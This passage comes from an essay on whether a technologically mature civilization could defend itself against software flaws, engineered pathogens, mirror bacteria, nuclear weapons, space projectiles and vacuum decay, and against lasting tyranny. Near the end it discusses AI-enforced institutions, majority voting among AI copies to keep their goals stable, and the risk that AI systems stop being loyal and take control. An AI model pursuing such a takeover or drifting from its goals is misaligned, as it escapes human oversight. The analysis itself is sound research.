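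New code keeps adding vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter found up to 0.033 reported vulnerabilities for every thousand lines that developers added or changed in OpenBSD, so a million lines of similar quality would add as many as 33. Repairs can also introduce flaws or fail to remove the original. In one sample of 4,080 security fixes, about 7 percent did not fully work. If 7 percent of all repairs leave something to repair again, clearing 100 flaws takes only about 108 repairs. New features are a larger problem than faulty repairs, and developers could reduce it by having AI check every change before release.

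A technologically mature civilization could also stop changing its most important programs. It might go on writing new software forever, but it would have less need to alter the program that runs a power station. If no new flaws were added, searchers as fast as those in the example would reduce 10,000 flaws to fewer than one in about ten years, assuming every flaw were equally easy to find. The search tools would also have stopped improving, so there would be no risk of a newer tool finding flaws that older ones had missed.

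### Known flaws that nobody fixes

In the Garfinkel and Dafoe model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. Real defenders also have to write a fix, check it and persuade people to install it. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that these steps are now the main constraint, because cheap scanning lets organizations find more flaws than they can fix.

The figures that Lbath and colleagues collected largely support this. Maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws that Google's Big Sleep project reported to them, but only 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly in bulk. The two sets differ in severity and age, so the reporting method can't explain the whole difference. Companies that use AI to search their own code have done much better, and three of them are releasing many times more fixes than before. Users still have to install those fixes,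 and in businesses, a fix for a program on people's computers can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines.

Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. In demonstrations, AI models have used published repairs to build attacks within hours. So far this hasn't made real attacks noticeably faster. The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Among flaws added to this list within 90 days of entering the CVE catalog, the median delay has been between two and five days every year since 2022. Attackers may not yet be using the best tools on a large scale, or the list may not capture what they do.

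A civilization could therefore find every software flaw and still be exposed to many of them. The second of the three claims about maturity is that defenses catch up with known dangers, and even in software this takes work beyond finding the flaws. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can repair flaws and deliver the repairs quickly.

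### Proof instead of searching

Searching a program for flaws can't prove that it has none, but formal verification can. Its users write an exact description of what the program should do, then construct a computer-checked mathematical proof that it does this for every possible input.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel that controls what the other programs on a machine are allowed to do. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, the proof had about 200,000, and the whole effort took roughly twenty person-years. At the same rate, verifying the 185,000 lines of curl would take more than 400 person-years. Rice's theorem rules out any method that could check every possible program for properties like these, but developers can choose to write programs that they know how to prove correct.

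AI is making proofs easier to produce. Anthropic has reported proofs that functions in 123 software libraries can't crash, though only for inputs up to a certain size. This guarantee is much narrower than seL4's, since a program can run without crashing and still leak a password. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence as weak because it comes from one company's report, and say that nobody has yet shown how to verify large existing programs.

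A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. The seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked as its manual described, and that description left out how long operations take. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in most modern processors that could let one program learn another's secrets from small differences in timing. Engineers call such a leak a side channel. The proof was correct but did not cover this kind of leak. Other verified systems have also failed mostly where they interact with unverified ones.

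Developers can extend a proof to cover timing, if processor makers cooperate, and then to cover electrical power or radio emissions. A mature civilization that understood its hardware completely might be able to list every way information can leak from it. Knowing that the list was complete would be the same problem as knowing that the urn was empty, but on a much smaller scale. A processor is a single object that engineers designed, and they could choose a simpler design if they couldn't fully analyze the one they had.

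### Permanent ciphers and temporary ones

Cryptography has at least one defense that no future discovery can break. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each letter of a message with a random letter from a secret key that is as long as the message. A five-letter result might stand for NORTH under one key and SOUTH under another, and every other five-letter message is equally possible, so an eavesdropper learns only the message's length. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. The proof holds for any amount of computing power, including that of a technologically mature civilization.

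The guarantee holds only if the key is truly random, kept secret by both sides, and never reused. During the 1940s, the Soviet Union reused some of its pads, which allowed American codebreakers to read parts of about 3,000 messages. Both sides must also exchange in advance a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send, so the method is useless for buying something from an unfamiliar website.

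Most ciphers on the internet use short keys instead, and their security rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. No one has proved that these problems are hard, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in mathematics. People trust the ciphers mainly because experts have tried for decades to break them and failed.

Such a record can end suddenly. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was designed to withstand even quantum computers. Researchers had studied the idea behind it for about eleven years, and SIKE had just reached the fourth round of the US government's competition to choose new cryptography standards. Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

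The most widely used ciphers have survived for much longer than SIKE did, but that is still the same kind of evidence. Neither they nor the newer standards for resisting quantum computers have a complete proof of security, so they could eventually be broken too. A cipher can be replaced, but the replacement can't protect messages that people have already sent, because anyone who recorded them could read them after breaking the old cipher.

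The end of mathematical discovery would help here only if the discoveries included proofs about which ciphers are secure. A mature civilization might have proved that certain ciphers are secure, in which case their security would be as permanent as the one-time pad's, and they would be far more convenient. It might instead have proved that every convenient cipher can be broken, and have to go back to delivering keys by hand. Or it might have found neither a proof nor an attack, and still trust its ciphers, as people do today, because attempts to break them have failed, though over a longer period.

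### How far other dangers resemble software

Defenders can rewrite software, an advantage they often lack in the physical world. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, with no single answer overall. One defensive advantage he lists is that defenders decide what the digital terrain looks like. Google wrote more of its Android system in languages that prevent common memory-handling mistakes, and the share of vulnerabilities caused by those mistakes fell from 76 percent in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025. The same change would do less for curl, where Stenberg attributes only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities to such mistakes.

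Once developers have written a fix, copying it to a billion machines costs almost nothing. Vaccines need factories and willing patients, and stronger buildings have to be constructed one at a time. Developers can also change the code that makes a software attack possible, whereas nobody can change the physical laws that make a nuclear chain reaction possible.

Software also differs in that a developer who understands a flaw can usually remove it, which is why finding flaws faster eventually helps the defender in the Garfinkel and Dafoe model. In the "easy nukes" scenario, everyone already understands the danger, but that doesn't stop anyone from building a bomb. Further research would help only if it led to a way to stop the explosion or the person planning it. Engineered pathogens fall somewhere between the two. Learning how a pathogen enters human cells may help people design a vaccine,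 but the vaccine doesn't make a person less susceptible until they receive it.

Failures in software have been survivable so far, too. Two attacks in 2017 caused more than $10 billion of damage, yet the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* notes that most developed countries' official statistics attribute no deaths to cyberattacks. One estimate is that attacks on US hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The article's main explanation for why deaths are so rare is that people rarely leave their safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines canceled flights across the country, but the planes already in the air landed safely because pilots and controllers could manage without it.

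Software defenders have been able to lose many times and learn from it. A 10 percent chance that an attacker knows of one more flaw in a browser is a good result for its developers, who can repair the flaw after the first attack. The same chance that an attacker knows of a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release would be a disaster. Software defenders could lose some of this room for error if people gave software direct control of more things that can kill, with nobody able to take over when it failed.

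## Dangers that might have no defense even with mature technology

Outside software, how safe a mature civilization could be depends on which dangers exist and what defenses against them are physically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists four kinds of destructive technology that rapid progress might bring: new biological weapons, swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. Writers on the distant future add weapons that cross space at nearly the speed of light, and accidents that change matter or space itself.

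### Engineered pathogens

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered pathogen could spread faster than a natural one, resist treatment, stay dormant for longer and kill almost everyone it infected. A single release could kill most people on Earth unless they had made substantial preparations, such as stockpiling protective suits. Such preparations are fairly simple and work against new pathogens. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued for this kind of defense in 2022, and Carl Shulman's optimism about biological threats relies on it.

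An airborne germ has to travel from one person's lungs to another's, and its designer can do little to get it through a good filter. Making it smaller would not help much, because the best filters catch the smallest particles more easily than slightly larger ones. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria, and some wavelengths barely penetrate human skin, so lamps that emit them could run in occupied rooms.

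Suppose fresh air replaces the air in a room twice an hour, and filters and lamps remove germs as fast as another 38 replacements an hour would. The air then contains a twentieth as many germs as it would with the fresh air alone. If a disease spread only through the air in rooms like this, a case that would otherwise infect ten people would infect 0.5 on average, and a thousand cases would dwindle to about one after ten rounds of infection. People also infect one another at close range, so they would need respirators too. A good reusable respirator cuts the germs its wearer breathes in by a factor of ten or more. At $30 each, respirators for everyone on Earth would cost $240 billion, about 0.2 percent of what the world produces in a year.

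A pathogen that spread silently for months would be harder to stop. Laboratories could look for it by reading the genetic material in wastewater and flagging any sequence that was quickly becoming more common. If they noticed it when one person in a thousand had caught it, eight million people would already be carrying it. The rest could still protect themselves if they already had protective equipment and could get food without taking it off. A well-prepared civilization could therefore probably defend itself against airborne pathogens that infect people. Protecting crops and wild animals would be much harder.

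### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria would threaten plants and animals as well as people. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In 2024, scientists thought making one was at least a decade away.

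Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that prey on bacteria also depend on those shapes. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones, might evade both and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants around the world. Some of these scientists had previously hoped to make mirror cells. Biologists had discussed mirror organisms for decades before many of them recognized the danger, so a civilization that believed it knew every threat could also be overlooking one.

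Since then, scientists have discussed possible limits on research at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation is not binding. Researchers disagree about how to treat work on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

People would have some defenses against mirror bacteria. Filters and ultraviolet light would work as well as they do against ordinary bacteria, and mirror-image antibiotics would affect mirror bacteria just as the originals affect ordinary ones. But nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Mirror viruses might control the bacteria, though nobody knows how well. If the viruses failed, people might have to grow all their food in sealed buildings while much of the natural world died, so it would be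 far better never to make the bacteria.

### Drones and self-replicating machines

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Drone swarms are currently much cheaper to build than to stop. However, insect-sized drones can't carry much energy, so walls and metal mesh would block most of them, and a mature civilization could keep its own defensive drones. The outcome is unclear and might depend on how quickly people could get indoors.

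Machines that copied themselves from ordinary materials would be more worrying, because an attacker would need to build only one. Living things show that physics allows rapid copying. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a population of fruit flies can double its total mass in less than a week, even though each fly has a brain and a digestive system. Nielsen notes that something like a runaway replicator has transformed the Earth at least twice, when life began and when early microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. He finds it plausible that such a machine could be easy to create and hard to defend against except by preventing its development.

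The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas was more hopeful. In a 2000 study of machines that consume living matter, he concluded that watchful defenders could detect them early in every scenario he examined. The machines would give off heat because taking molecules apart and rebuilding them uses energy, about 100 million joules per kilogram by his estimate. The Earth's living things contain roughly a trillion tonnes of dry matter. Machines that converted all of it in 20 months would release heat about a hundred times as fast as humanity does now, which Freitas estimated would warm the planet by about 4 degrees Celsius. If they did it in a week, they would release heat about as fast as the Earth receives energy from sunlight.

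But the heat would be hard to notice while there were few machines. One gram would need 60 doublings to reach a trillion tonnes. By the time there were 1,000 tonnes, only 30 doublings would remain, which would take a month if the machines doubled every day. Defenders would need their own machines already in place. If they had a million tonnes, the attacker's gram would need 40 doublings to catch up. Defense seems likely to win, but only if monitoring reaches everywhere that replicators could grow.

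### Nuclear explosives

Bostrom suggests that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible, and he is very probably right if he means a shield around a city. Chemical bonds hold every solid material together, and no invention could make them much stronger. The fission of one kilogram of uranium releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, enough to vaporize some 1,300 tonnes of carbon, which takes more energy per kilogram to vaporize than almost any other substance.

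Thick concrete or rock helps protect people from nuclear explosions. One man survived the Hiroshima bomb in a concrete basement about 170 meters from the point directly below the explosion. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its whole population. At $2,000 per place, shelters for everyone on Earth would cost $16 trillion, about a seventh of the world's annual output. But shelters save only the people who reach them in time, and in the "easy nukes" scenario nobody would get a warning. Interceptors can shoot down missiles, but they can't stop a bomb that somebody assembles near its target.

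The remaining option is to disperse the population by giving up cities. Eight billion people spread evenly over the Earth's land would live at about 54 per square kilometer. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed about 13 square kilometers, so a similar bomb would kill around 700 people instead of roughly 100,000. If each member of an apocalyptic residual of eight thousand set off one such bomb, they would kill about 5.6 million people. That is less than a tenth of one percent of humanity, far below Bostrom's 15 percent threshold for devastation.

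Attackers who could build many bombs would still threaten a dispersed population. If each of the eight thousand set off one bomb a week without getting caught, they would kill about 290 million people in a year, not counting fallout. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a vastly larger industrial base could produce vastly larger arsenals. They consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely with arsenals many times larger. Smoke that blocked sunlight around the world would harm people wherever they lived, so survivors would need stored food, indoor farms or settlements beyond Earth.

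### Projectiles and beams in space

Settlements elsewhere could come under attack too. The kinetic energy of an object with mass m moving at speed v is

(γ − 1) × mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At 90 percent of light speed, γ is about 2.29, so a one-tonne object has about 1.16 × 10²⁰ joules. That is equivalent to 28 billion tonnes of TNT, or nearly two million Hiroshima bombs. Launching it would take about a fifth of the energy that humanity uses in a year, even without any waste. A civilization that captured all the Sun's light would collect that much in less than a millionth of a second.

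Defenders who saw the launch would have some warning, because light from it would arrive before the projectile.

| Launched from | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune's orbit | 28 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| The nearest star beyond the Sun | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Defenders could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. If they reached it a light-year away, changing its sideways speed by about 20 centimeters per second would make it miss the Earth. They could also scatter dust in its path, since a collision with a single gram could release as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT. In a 2026 video about war between galaxies, Wiblin concludes that launching projectiles takes far more resources than deflecting them. A guided projectile could steer back on course, but only until it ran out of fuel.

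A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack itself. But an attacker ten light-years away has to aim using information that is ten years old, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. If a space habitat had meanwhile changed its velocity by one meter per second in an unpredictable direction, it could be more than 600,000 kilometers from where the attacker expected. To be sure of hitting it with a beam one kilometer wide, the attacker would have to cover over a trillion spots.

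Planets can't dodge like this, so a civilization confined to one planet would be very vulnerable, while one spread among many moving habitats could survive. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an online critique of the analysis Wiblin draws on, finds a very large error in how that analysis treats the spread of laser beams, but accepts that the main conclusion may still hold.

### Strangelets and vacuum decay

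Dispersal works against weapons that have to find each target separately. It would also help against strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might be more stable than ordinary atomic nuclei. Physicists have considered whether a particle accelerator could produce a negatively charged strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. The strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei and might convert them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the planet. Dispersal would help because the strange matter would still have to cross space to reach another planet.

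Vacuum decay would be much worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a bubble of lower-energy space could then form and expand. As the online essay *Destroying the universe* explains, bubbles form in a fizzy drink for a similar reason. A bubble gains energy in proportion to its volume but has to pay for its surface. Ignoring gravity, the energy needed to make one of radius r is

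4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

where σ is the energy cost per unit of surface and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε shrinks away, and a larger one keeps growing. Its wall would soon move at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

No message could warn distant settlements in time. If the bubble's wall moved slower than light by one part in a trillion, people 1,000 light-years away would see it about 0.03 seconds before it arrived. They could not deflect it or hide from it, and having more settlements within the galaxy would not save any of them. Only the expansion of the universe offers some protection, because nothing sent from here today, including a bubble, can ever reach galaxies more than about 17 billion light-years away.

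### What natural collisions can rule out

The best-known safety analysis of such accidents dates from 2000, when the physicist Robert Jaffe and three colleagues assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new particle accelerator in New York. They pointed out that similar collisions had occurred naturally for billions of years. High-energy nuclei from space, known as cosmic rays, constantly hit the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop them, and they have not destroyed it.

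*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the Moon's survival is stronger evidence against a high risk than against a small one. Under its most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon if the accelerator were almost certain to cause a disaster. If the accelerator's risk were one in 10,000, the expected number would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving.

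Evidence about vacuum decay also suffers from survivorship bias. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to get around this by using the date the Earth formed. Suppose something destroyed the average region of space every 100 million years. A planet that formed a billion years before the Earth would have been about 22,000 times as likely to last long enough to produce observers. Nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such disasters strike any given place less than once in a billion years, and that the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion a year.

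*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the reasoning contains a fundamental error and that the accelerator figure doesn't follow. It objects, among other things, that hostile robots, for example, would be more likely to colonize existing planets than to wait for new ones to form. The Earth's late formation is therefore poor evidence about the risk from such robots. It is better evidence about vacuum decay, which would prevent any later planets from forming.

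Even a correct bound of this kind would be weak evidence about deliberate acts. Cosmic-ray collisions normally involve two particles, and *Destroying the universe* argues that high-energy collisions among many particles have never happened naturally. Billions of years of natural collisions would therefore not show what would happen if someone deliberately arranged one.

The safety argument itself might also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the risk that an argument calculates from the risk that remains if it is flawed:

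P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a trillion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If it does, the risk is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in a billion, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. The New York accelerator had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety report had ignored survivorship bias. A mature civilization would have had much longer to check its arguments, but it would also need much smaller risks to last for billions of years.

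### Whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay

Physicists disagree about whether vacuum decay is possible at all. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues approached 105 experts and received 20 answers. The average probability that vacuum decay is possible was 45.6 percent, but the answers varied widely. Seven experts gave between 70 and 95 percent, because the standard theory of particle physics predicts that it is possible. Seven gave 10 percent or less, mostly because they doubted that the theory holds at the high energies involved. The other six gave 50 percent, often to show that they had no idea.

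The experts then assumed that space could decay and estimated the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it do so. Eleven of the 20 gave a probability of zero. Some reasoned that the hot early universe or later natural events would already have triggered the decay. Five gave 90 percent or more because they thought sufficiently advanced technology could do anything that physics allows. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent, but the individual answers they describe imply an average of at least 25 percent. The sample is small, and Stone and colleagues suspect that some physicists may have given low answers to avoid alarming the public about existing accelerators, which they do not consider dangerous.

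*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25 percent. It calculates that one route would take less than a kilojoule, but nobody knows how to prepare the particles in the required state. That difficulty might remain even at technological maturity. In an online discussion, Lukas Finnveden gave a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms as an example of something that physics describes but nobody could make, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

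### Whether spreading out could increase the risk

That discussion followed JordanStone's (2025) EA Forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, which argued that a civilization spread across the galaxy would eventually destroy itself. Each settled star system would have a small chance of starting something like vacuum decay, and over billions of years, one almost certainly would. Toby Ord replied with a model that shows both the benefit and the danger of dispersal. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. If any planet survives, its people resettle the others.

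| Planets | Chance per century of losing everything |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

In Ord's example, the first few planets make civilization much safer by acting as backups, but after the sixth, each new planet adds more risk than it removes. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern doesn't depend on them as long as any planet could destroy all the others. With 100 billion settled systems, each system's risk would have to be about one in ten trillion per century to keep the total risk to 1 percent. Ord suggested that most settlements might have to be incapable of causing such a disaster, for example because they contained only machines.

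Finnveden doubted several items on JordanStone's list of galaxy-wide dangers. He thought an advanced civilization could find and destroy hostile replicators before they became too powerful, and that moving targets would give defenders the advantage in war. He also noted that JordanStone's 50 percent for vacuum decay corresponded to the chance that it was possible at all, and that the experts had given a much lower chance that anyone could trigger it. Spacecraft flying apart at nearly light speed might not escape every disaster, as another reader hoped they could, because their speeds do not simply add up. Two craft leaving in opposite directions at 70 percent of light speed separate at 94 percent, so a vacuum decay bubble that started near one could still catch the other.

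JordanStone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, moved closer to Finnveden's view and now expects physics to favor defenders in space. Vacuum decay and faster-than-light travel remain possible exceptions, and JordanStone's estimate of the probability that galaxy-wide dangers are real still varies from 20 to 70 percent "depending on the day".

JordanStone also collected 100 threats from space and counted how many were discovered in each decade. The rate seemed to have passed its peak, as one would expect if undiscovered threats were running out. But the post still assumes that more than half of all galaxy-wide dangers are unknown, and the slower rate may just mean that physicists need better theories or instruments to find the rest.

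The table gives a rough judgment of each danger for a mature civilization that has had time to prepare.

| Danger | Best defense | Who seems to win | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne pathogens | Clean air, respirators, early detection | Defender | Moderate |
| Mirror bacteria | Never making them; drugs and sealed buildings | Defender for people, attacker for wild nature | Low |
| Tiny drones | Walls, mesh, defensive drones | Unclear | Low |
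| Nuclear explosives | Dispersal and deep shelters | Attacker against cities, defender against scattered people unless bombs are very numerous | High for cities, moderate otherwise |
| Self-replicating machines | Monitoring and defensive machines already in place | Defender | Low to moderate |
| Near-light-speed projectiles | Deflection and moving habitats | Attacker against planets, defender against scattered habitats | Moderate |
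| Strangelets | Distance between settlements | Defender, if settlements are far apart | Low; strangelets may not exist |
| Vacuum decay | None known | Attacker, if anyone can trigger it | High that defense fails, low that triggering is possible |

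## Permanent safeguards once invention has stopped

A civilization with no technical defense against a weapon could still survive by preventing anyone from using it. At present, new inventions can make the rules against such use obsolete. For example, inspectors can watch the few large plants that enrich uranium, but they would miss a new method that worked in a small workshop. A technologically mature civilization would already know the easiest method and could design its inspections around it. Apart from new combinations of old technologies, the threats would stay the same, and people could spend centuries improving the institutions that guard against them.

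### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four ways to keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. An end to invention would help with all of them, but not equally.

Restricting technology is a poor general solution today. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He has more hope for narrow limits, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers. At maturity it would be too late to prevent any discovery. Governments could still restrict equipment and materials, and they would know exactly which ones to restrict, but this would not help against "easy nukes".

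Changing motives works best when only a few governments have to change. A weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the countries that had it felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. The approach works badly when everyone is tempted, as in Bostrom's example of an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting them took a saving of 2 percent instead of 1, this would avert disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

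He also doubts that anyone could reduce the apocalyptic residual to zero without re-engineering human nature worldwide. A mature civilization might be able to do that. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and probably those of their own children. A population designed never to want mass destruction would need little policing, but whoever chose its preferences could also make it unable to object to anything else.

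Preventive policing would become more predictable because no new methods of concealment would appear, but criminals would already have the best methods possible. If hiding a plot is fundamentally easier than detecting one, the police would be at a permanent disadvantage.

Global governance would probably benefit most. Countries would have as long as they needed to negotiate, and none could hope that a secret breakthrough would soon make a treaty unnecessary. But lack of time is only part of the difficulty. Bostrom points out that the nuclear powers spent well over $10 trillion on their arsenals during the Cold War, and that both sides understood the danger. Several decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament. Governments did better with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but giving up those chemicals didn't leave any country open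 to attack.

Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everybody at risk. Bostrom thinks policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make further technological development safe.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit constantly. AI programs interpret the recordings and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides identities until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, and he does not claim that the system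 would be desirable overall.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring all eight billion people would take about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. The $140 is an illustration, not an estimate of what the system would cost, but computing prices suggest how long it might take to reach that figure. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, notes that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers that were probably about as powerful as a human brain. Running one such machine day and night for each person would have cost about $88,000 per person a year, more than 600 times Bostrom's figure. The paper adds that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the yearly cost would take 11 to 36 years to fall to $140. A real system could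 cost less, since much simpler programs could do most of the monitoring.

False alarms might be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose that eight thousand of the world's eight billion people are planning mass destruction, and the system flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even to achieve that ratio, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000, which would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

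The system would also have to stop almost every attempt. If each of the eight thousand made one attempt a year, and any success ended civilization, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 12 billion for civilization to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

Negotiation might leave fewer people for safeguards to stop. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that Bostrom groups different kinds of malicious people together. Some threaten destruction to get something else, and governments could negotiate with them. That would leave only those who want destruction for its own sake.

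Another approach is to monitor dangerous objects instead of people. In *Surveil things, not people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) accepts that one person's share of humanity's resources may some day be enough to destroy the world. But most dangerous technologies depend on equipment that is hard to make. Christiano imagines a single agency that controls all advanced technology by guarding factories, chip plants and data centers. Criminals could get around it only by building their own industry. That would take hundreds of people working together, and police can already watch groups that large without watching everyone.

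Guarding equipment would suit a mature civilization well, because no new invention would let people make dangerous things without the guarded factories. But it works only if dangerous things are hard to make even with the best possible methods. If mature technology could build almost anything from common materials in a small machine, the agency would have to control every such machine, and monitoring equipment would become almost the same as monitoring people.

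### Why institutions might stop changing

MacAskill argues that the forces that have kept societies changing may come to an end, so a safeguard might last a million years even though no government has come close. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles in one slot.

Technology is one of these forces. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of farming, which brought large groups of people together and favored more hierarchical societies. The printing press later helped spread Protestantism. MacAskill argues that such upheavals will become rarer as civilization approaches technological maturity, because fewer possible inventions will remain, and that they will stop at maturity. Advanced AI would also make leaders better at predicting events and avoiding mistakes.

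This argument covers only one source of change. Even without new inventions, societies can change when new political or religious ideas spread, leaders die, or countries invade one another. MacAskill therefore relies on AI to remove most of the other sources. He supposes that one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It could train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the system control of robotic police and soldiers. Storing copies in many places would protect the system from accidents. Because the working systems might change as they learned, the government could restart the original to check them. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

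World government might not be necessary. Two countries could agree to build all their military and police systems to obey a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure they complied. Neither would then have to trust the other's future leaders.

Finnveden and colleagues make the most detailed case that such institutions could last. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set one up and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of the goals they mention is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

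Computers can preserve the goals as information by copying them and correcting any errors. A harder problem is that AI systems have to keep learning, and what they learn might alter their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several systems with different experiences decide independently and then take a majority vote. If each has a 1 percent chance of having gone wrong, a majority of five will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion.

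Those odds assume that the systems go wrong independently, but a persuasive, mistaken argument might mislead all eleven. Finnveden and colleagues propose presenting the evidence to different copies in different orders and testing them often. In the extreme, an institution could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, or stop philosophy altogether.

They are confident that an institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less confident that its AI systems would stay loyal. Their argument is about what is feasible, not what is likely, and it assumes that people learn how to reliably give AI systems goals. If people fail, the three expect AI systems with other goals to take control. They see alien civilizations as the main outside threat, but expect no encounter with one for billions of years.

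### How a bad regime could last

These methods would also work for bad goals. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have copied his own mind in the 1950s. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him, and without outside interference the regime might never have ended.

Long life alone would probably not keep a dictator in power permanently. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years if nobody aged. Most lose power in other ways, including coups, and a coup needs soldiers willing to join it or stand aside. A ruler with loyal machines in place of soldiers would face much less danger from the people around him, and a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

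A regime could acquire all of this gradually. MacAskill describes a government that can keep itself in power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If it has a 5 percent chance of losing power in each stage, it will eventually fall, but it has a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 stages, which together last more than ten million years. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves with each stage, the regime has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever.

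An end to invention would make such a regime harder to remove, because invention has often helped to bring cruel regimes down. Merchants and manufacturers who grew rich from trade and industry demanded a share of the power that landowners had held for centuries. In a mature civilization, no new industry would create a rival class, and no new weapon or means of communication would give rebels an advantage their rulers had not prepared for.

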